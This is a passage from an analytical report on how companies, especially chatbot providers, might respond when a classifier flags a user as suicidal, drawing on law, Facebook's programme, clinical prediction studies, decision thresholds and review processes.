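All of these places allow a company to show a helpline banner based on a classifier's output alone. California and New York require covered companies to give this kind of help, and waiting for a reviewer would make it harder to comply. In the EU, the company still needs a legal ground for scanning messages, but the banner is too minor to fall under Article 22.

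Suspending an account because its owner seems suicidal is much harder to justify in Europe. The company would need the user's explicit consent, a specific law that allows it, or a human reviewer who makes the actual decision. A public platform would also have to give the user reasons and a complaint process that involves a person. In the United States, none of the companion laws in force requires companies to suspend accounts or to have a person review a suspension first. A user who lost an account there would mostly have to rely on the company's own terms of service.

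None of the rules in force clearly requires a company to call the police about a suicidal adult. China's rules require companies to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and Adam's Law concerns children. In the EU, a call made by software alone would usually be unlawful unless the user had consented in advance. In the United States, it might be lawful if the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception applies and a court accepts that a classifier's output can support a good-faith belief.

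The law also limits when police who receive the call can enter a home. In *Case v. Montana*, decided in January 2026, the US Supreme Court held that police may enter without a warrant or probable cause if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or in imminent danger of serious injury. In that case, a man's former girlfriend had told police that he threatened to kill himself while on the phone with her, and through his windows officers had seen an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. A classifier's flag alone would usually be far weaker evidence, and no court appears to have decided whether it could justify entering a home without a warrant.

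## How to combine several signals in one decision process

Extra evidence improves a decision only if it adds information the classifier did not already have. Facebook's suicide prevention programme, which began using machine learning in 2017, is the best-documented attempt to act on several kinds of evidence at once. It has led to thousands of calls to emergency services.

### Facebook's programme

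In the system Facebook (2018) described on its engineering blog, one classifier scored the text of a post and another scored the comments below it. A third model combined these scores with details such as the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post was on the person's own timeline or a friend's. Posts with a high enough combined score went to a trained reviewer. Timing matters because experts consider the early morning hours and Sundays common times for suicidal thoughts, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018).

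The comments were useful because the people who wrote them often knew the person and might know things the post left out. Posts that reviewers judged to be emergencies tended to attract comments such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts tended to attract ones like "I'm here for you". Facebook added a classifier trained on comments from the most serious cases.

Early versions of the classifier flagged too many people who wrote that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. The engineers made progress when they trained it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. However, training on these judgments meant that the classifier would learn any mistake the reviewers made consistently.

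A reviewer who thought someone was at risk could show them helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. In serious cases, staff could call the local emergency services, and software helped them locate the person. In September 2018 Card counted more than 1,000 welfare checks that had begun with the software's flags. Two months later Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, put the number of reports at 3,500 in a year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. Her figure excluded Europe and cases that began with a user's report. It is unclear why the two counts differ so much, though some reports may not have led to a check.

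Neither count can be used to tell how many of these people were in danger. Facebook would not disclose the system's accuracy, and Davis argued that publishing too many details could let people game the system. That is a reason to keep the scoring rules secret, but it hardly justifies withholding how often responders found an emergency. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal researcher, also wanted someone to check whether fear of a police visit was stopping people from talking about suicide.

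In the European Union, the programme's software could remove a post, but employees could not review what the software had found. Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in early 2019 that it wanted to extend the full system to Europe. The commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) records its concerns about the legal basis and the safeguards for sensitive data. The commission suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first. In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the tool only to moderate content, and the commission had no significant concerns about that.

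Instagram's head wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) that software would make likely rule-breaking posts less visible and delete those it classified with the most confidence, but would not send them to anyone who could offer help. Staff in the EU could still review a post if another user reported it. An Instagram executive said regulators might treat a reviewer's decision to send someone resources as a "mental health assessment", according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*. The regulator's report does not mention the company's explanation.

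Reviewers began to see the software's flags from the United Kingdom in April 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not appear to have announced the same change for the EU since then. Its current page, *Suicide prevention*, says only that the technology helps get people support "in many countries".

The programme has grown elsewhere. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, or about 52 a day. That total seems to include posts that users reported, so it doesn't show how much the software's share has grown.

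Meta is also extending the approach to its chatbot, Meta AI. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents in four countries who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert, but Meta says it will do this while it improves its detection, so it could drop the review later. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about any user, adult or teenager, who seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. It has not said whether a person will review those cases.

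### What each kind of evidence adds

Facebook did not publish how much each signal improved its decisions. Hospital researchers have measured this for forecasts of suicide attempts.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,818 psychiatric patients at a Boston emergency department. The researchers collected each patient's answers to a tablet questionnaire, the clinician's assessment, and a risk score from health records. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a random patient who later attempted suicide had scored higher than a random patient who did not (a coin toss would give 0.5).

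| Evidence | AUC, attempts within one month | AUC, attempts within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The patients' answers alone predicted almost as well as all three sources together. The differences among the last four rows are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so the study doesn't show that anything improved on asking the patient. The questionnaire took 25 minutes on average, but a model that used only 20 of its questions and the records score did about as well as one that used all the questions.

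With that shorter model, the researchers put 29% of patients in a high-risk group, which accounted for 65% of the attempts in the next month. About 31% of the group made an attempt. This positive predictive value is high mainly because the base rate was about 13%. Even the patients with the lowest scores were at enough risk to make a safety plan cost-effective, so the hospital would not need a model to decide who got one.

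The study was limited to one hospital, and only 61% of patients completed the one-month survey. The comparison may also be unfair to clinicians, who had to estimate what would happen if the patient went untreated. If a clinician correctly saw that a patient was in danger and then prevented an attempt, the estimate would look wrong in the data.

Clinicians may collect better information than their overall ratings suggest. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a study of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals, led by Kate Bentley. Clinicians filled in a structured form and rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared this rating with a model that used all 87 items on the form. For predicting attempts within 90 days, the AUC was 0.77 for the rating and 0.87 for the model among outpatients,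 0.64 and 0.79 among inpatients, and 0.60 and 0.76 in emergency departments.

Some of that gap probably arises because a four-level rating can't separate patients finely. The model also used only what clinicians had recorded on the form, so the study doesn't measure the value of adding other health records. Still, it suggests that a company should have reviewers answer specific questions about a case, such as whether the user has a plan, as well as give an overall verdict.

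A higher AUC does not always improve decisions about the patients with the highest scores. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, examined 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where nurses asked patients the Columbia questions. For attempts within 30 days, the AUC was 0.73 for a model based on records, 0.82 for the patients' answers and between 0.87 and 0.89 for most ways of combining them. But among the top 5% of scores, the combinations found 70% to 76% of attempts, compared with 73% for the answers alone, and the PPV was about 2.5% for both. In the top 1%, the combinations were no better than the answers alone.

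The records mostly helped to rank the patients who were lower on the list, including those who had denied any suicidal thoughts. That could help a hospital decide whom to ask again, but it would be of little use to a company choosing which few users to report to the police.

Information about a patient's life can also help. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* covered 4,661 people discharged after coming to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts. Adding psychosocial factors to a model based on patient records improved its predictions, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor. All of these studies except Bentley's combined different sources of information. When researchers instead had several models vote on the same Reddit post, the vote did no better than the best single model.

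### How sure to be before acting

The inequality that sets a minimum PPV for a group of flags also gives a rule for one person. Let $p$ be the probability that the person is in acute danger, with $B$ and $H$ again the benefit of acting rightly and the harm of acting wrongly. The expected benefit is $pB$ and the expected harm is $(1-p)H$, so acting does more good than harm if

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

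Doctors have used this reasoning to decide when to treat a patient since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). Both $H$ and $B$ depend on the action, so each action needs its own threshold. In this table the values are invented, and the harm of a needless banner counts as 1:

| Action | $H$ | $B$ | Act if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
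| Message to a contact the user chose | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| Police visit | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |

$B$, the benefit of a police visit to someone in danger, is lower than the value of a life because it is an average over everyone in danger, most of whom would survive without the visit and some of whom it would not help. If a needed visit does four times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold for a visit is 20%. On any plausible values, the threshold for a visit is far higher than the one for a banner, so a company that uses one threshold for both will either fail to show the banner to people who need it or send police to people who don't need them.

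The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse one mistake is considered than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats anyone with at least a 5% chance of disease, which implies that the doctor considers a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Meta's policy of alerting the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous also implies a low threshold, but Meta has not given a number that parents could agree or disagree with.

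A low risk threshold can make sense when it leads to help that people welcome. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe an economic model of OxMIS, a tool that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. In the model, using OxMIS with a 1% threshold for more intensive care saved money and slightly improved patients' health.

A company should apply the threshold to each flag and not to the average, because an average above the threshold can include groups of flags that fall below it. The imaginary service with a million users had 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, a PPV of about 8%, which is above the 4.8% needed for a message to a contact. When its operators used a stricter cut-off, they kept 600 true flags and 999 false ones. The flags they dropped were 300 true and 8,991 false, a PPV of 3.2%. With the values in the table, messages would do more good than harm for the flags they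 kept, and the reverse for the flags they dropped.

### What a second reading adds

Suppose the service now hires reviewers with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They confirm 810 of the 900 true flags and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones. The PPV rises from 8% to about 62%, but the number of people missed also rises, from 100 to 190. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 10,890 flags takes about 1,815 hours. If that many flags arrive every week, the service needs about 45 full-time reviewers.

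This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so reviewers are no more likely to misjudge a message the classifier misclassified than any other message. That is unlikely to hold when both assess the same text. For example, both could easily mistake a convincing suicide note from a novel for a real one.

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of harmless users whom the classifier and the reviewer would each wrongly flag, the share whom both would flag is

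$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their judgements of harmless users, and 0 means that their errors are independent. The same formula gives the share of people in danger whom both would flag, with the two sensitivities in place of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The table uses the same $\rho$ for both groups. Its last two columns give the net benefit, which is the number of true flags minus the number of false ones multiplied by $H/B$:

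| Process | True flags | False flags | PPV | Net benefit of messages to contacts | Net benefit of police visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 400 | −9,090 |
| With review, $\rho = 0$ | 810 | 500 | 62% | 785 | 310 |
| With review, $\rho = 0.1$ | 819 | 2,666 | 24% | 686 | −1,847 |
| With review, $\rho = 0.25$ | 833 | 5,915 | 12% | 537 | −5,082 |

A correlation of only 0.1 cuts the PPV from 62% to 24%. Review still improves the messages to contacts, but the police visits now do more harm than good. For police visits, the most serious step, reviewers' general skill therefore matters less than their ability to recognise the harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags.

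Real tests often share far more of their errors. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 wrongly tested positive the first time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. The correlation between the two results in patients without cancer was 0.48.

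People and software read differently, so the errors of a classifier and the person who reads the chat after it may well be less correlated than those of a repeated test. But a classifier that learned from reviewers' past decisions, as Facebook's did, will probably repeat some of their mistakes. Automation bias raises the correlation further if reviewers see the score before they decide. The best remedy is to give reviewers evidence that the classifier lacked.

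Review also isn't the best choice at every level of risk. Pauker and Kassirer described two thresholds for a doctor who can order another test. Below the lower one, the doctor should leave the patient untreated. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and only between them is the test worth doing. Here are those thresholds for the imaginary reviewers, assuming that their errors are independent and that review costs nothing and takes no time:

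| Action | Review if $p$ is above | Act without review if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Message to a contact | 0.3% | 32% |
| Police visit | 5.3% | 90% |

Once reviewers' wages are counted, human review of a banner isn't worth the cost. Sending the police without human review would require a calibrated probability of at least 90%, not just a high score. At a base rate of one in a thousand, that would take a likelihood ratio of about 9,500, compared with 90 for the imaginary classifier. Delay from review lowers this threshold, but it would have to remove most of the benefit of a visit to bring the threshold near the probability implied by an ordinary flag.

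### A process for a flagged user

The steps below are for a chatbot company whose classifier has flagged an adult user. The company shows a helpline banner immediately, then uses these steps to decide whether to do anything more.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the user directly | Evidence, mostly from hospitals |
| 2. Seek context from outside the flagged text | Evidence, mostly from hospitals |
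| 3. Grade severity | Mixed evidence |
| 4. Choose the least intrusive adequate action | Judgement, with some evidence on harms |
| 5. Set a default in case no reviewer answers | Judgement |
| 6. Notify the user | Mostly judgement |
| 7. Allow a challenge | Judgement, and the law in some places |
| 8. Carry cancellations through | Judgement |
| 9. Audit unflagged cases | Evidence from research on medical tests |

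**Asking and looking for context.** Vanderbilt's nurses asked every patient three of the six questions on the short form of the Columbia scale, which cover a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts and past suicidal behaviour. They asked the other three, about method, intent and plan, only if the patient reported suicidal thoughts. Patients reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour at about 4.5% of visits, and these visits accounted for 69% of the suicide attempts in the next 30 days. A chatbot could ask the same questions in the conversation.

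The other 31% of attempts followed visits at which the patient had reported nothing. A "no" should therefore lower the estimated risk but not automatically cancel the flag. Nobody has shown that the questions work as well when a chatbot asks them, though Nock and colleagues cite research in which patients often disclosed more to a computer than to a clinician.

Facebook regarded friends' reports and comments as its strongest signals. Context is harder for a chatbot company to find because private chats have no comments from friends. The chatbot can ask whether the user is alone, whether anyone else knows, and what has happened that day, and pass the answers to the reviewer. Notes from earlier conversations help less than they seem to if the classifier has already used them.

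**Grading severity.** A reviewer needs a severity grade to tell whether someone has a wish to be dead or a plan for tonight, because the two require different help. The grade is less useful for predicting attempts. At Vanderbilt, 2.6% of visits with any positive grade preceded an attempt within 30 days, compared with 3.8% of visits with the top grade. Treatment may have narrowed this gap, since the software recommended interventions for everyone with a positive grade. A company should use the grade to decide what help to offer and how quickly, but shouldn't treat the top grade as proof that an attempt is likely.

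The 50% threshold for a police visit comes from comparing the visit with doing nothing. If the company can message a chosen contact instead, it should count only the benefit and harm that the visit adds beyond the message. In the invented figures, the visit adds 2,000 units of benefit and 3,900 of harm, so the threshold rises to 3,900/5,900, or 66%. Even the imaginary reviewers' 62% would then be too low for a visit. A milder step also has to be capable of working in time. If a user has just taken an overdose, a message that the contact may not read until morning is inadequate, and the company has to choose between urging the user to call an ambulance and calling one for them.

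Evidence can inform these values. In Pennsylvania, for example, involuntary hospital stays seemed to harm patients whose cases were borderline. But no study can determine how many needless visits are worth one life, so whoever sets the threshold should state the values behind it.

**When no reviewer answers.** A review queue can back up overnight, and a company with no rule for unreviewed flags will in effect do nothing about them. A sensible default might differ by action. The banner would stay, and an unreviewed flag would never lead to a police visit. The company could ask users at sign-up whether to message their contact if nobody has reviewed the case within an hour. With the invented values above, sending that message would make sense only for the higher-scoring flags. If a user reports an overdose, the system should alert a second reviewer within minutes while the chatbot offers a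 one-tap emergency call. No study appears to have compared such defaults.

The company should tell the user what it is considering before it contacts anyone, as OpenAI does in Trusted Contact, and should give the user's reply to the reviewer as new evidence. In some studies, people hid suicidal thoughts because they did not know what would happen if they disclosed them, which indirectly supports telling users what to expect. But a warning that police are coming could lead someone to attempt suicide sooner or leave the house, so in emergencies the company should tell the user afterwards instead.

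If a user objects to a decision, a different reviewer should decide the case before seeing the first decision. European law already gives people a right to contest some of these decisions. A successful challenge also helps the company find a false positive it might otherwise have missed.

A cancelled alert can still do harm if the people who received it don't hear of the cancellation or have already acted. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a Baltimore County high school mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Police surrounded a group of students with guns drawn and detained four of them, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The district's safety department cancelled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon, but it is unclear from the report whether this was before or after the police arrived. The vendor said its staff had verified the image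 and passed it on "within seconds", and both the vendor and the superintendent said the system had worked as intended.

The company should keep a list of everyone who receives a suicide alert. If the flag turns out to be false, the company should send each of them a cancellation and get confirmation that they have read it. It should also correct its own records, because a note about the false flag in the user's history could make another false flag more likely.

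Reviewers can't find out whom the classifier misses unless they also check people it didn't flag. Fanshawe and colleagues note that estimates of a test's accuracy are biased when researchers check the true condition of only some patients, which often happens when a positive result decides who gets checked. Mosseri reported that software had detected more than 80% of the American accounts that Meta's staff referred to local organisations and emergency services in autumn 2020. That figure doesn't measure the software's sensitivity, because it leaves out at-risk people whom neither the software nor another user noticed.

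The imaginary classifier missed 100 people among 989,110 unflagged users, so a purely random audit of 10,000 would include about one of them. As with recalibration, the company should sample some scores more heavily than others, in this case those just below the threshold.

The company can also check the classifier against reports from friends and relatives. If reviewers confirm that 200 of the reported users are in danger, and the classifier had already flagged 120 of them, its sensitivity would appear to be 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because friends and software both tend to notice people who state their intentions plainly. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people whom the first has missed. Any audit in which a person only rereads the chat has the same problem. To find users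 who hid their intentions from both the software and the reader, the company would need to learn what happened to them later, for instance by asking users who agree to follow-up whether they were in danger at the time.
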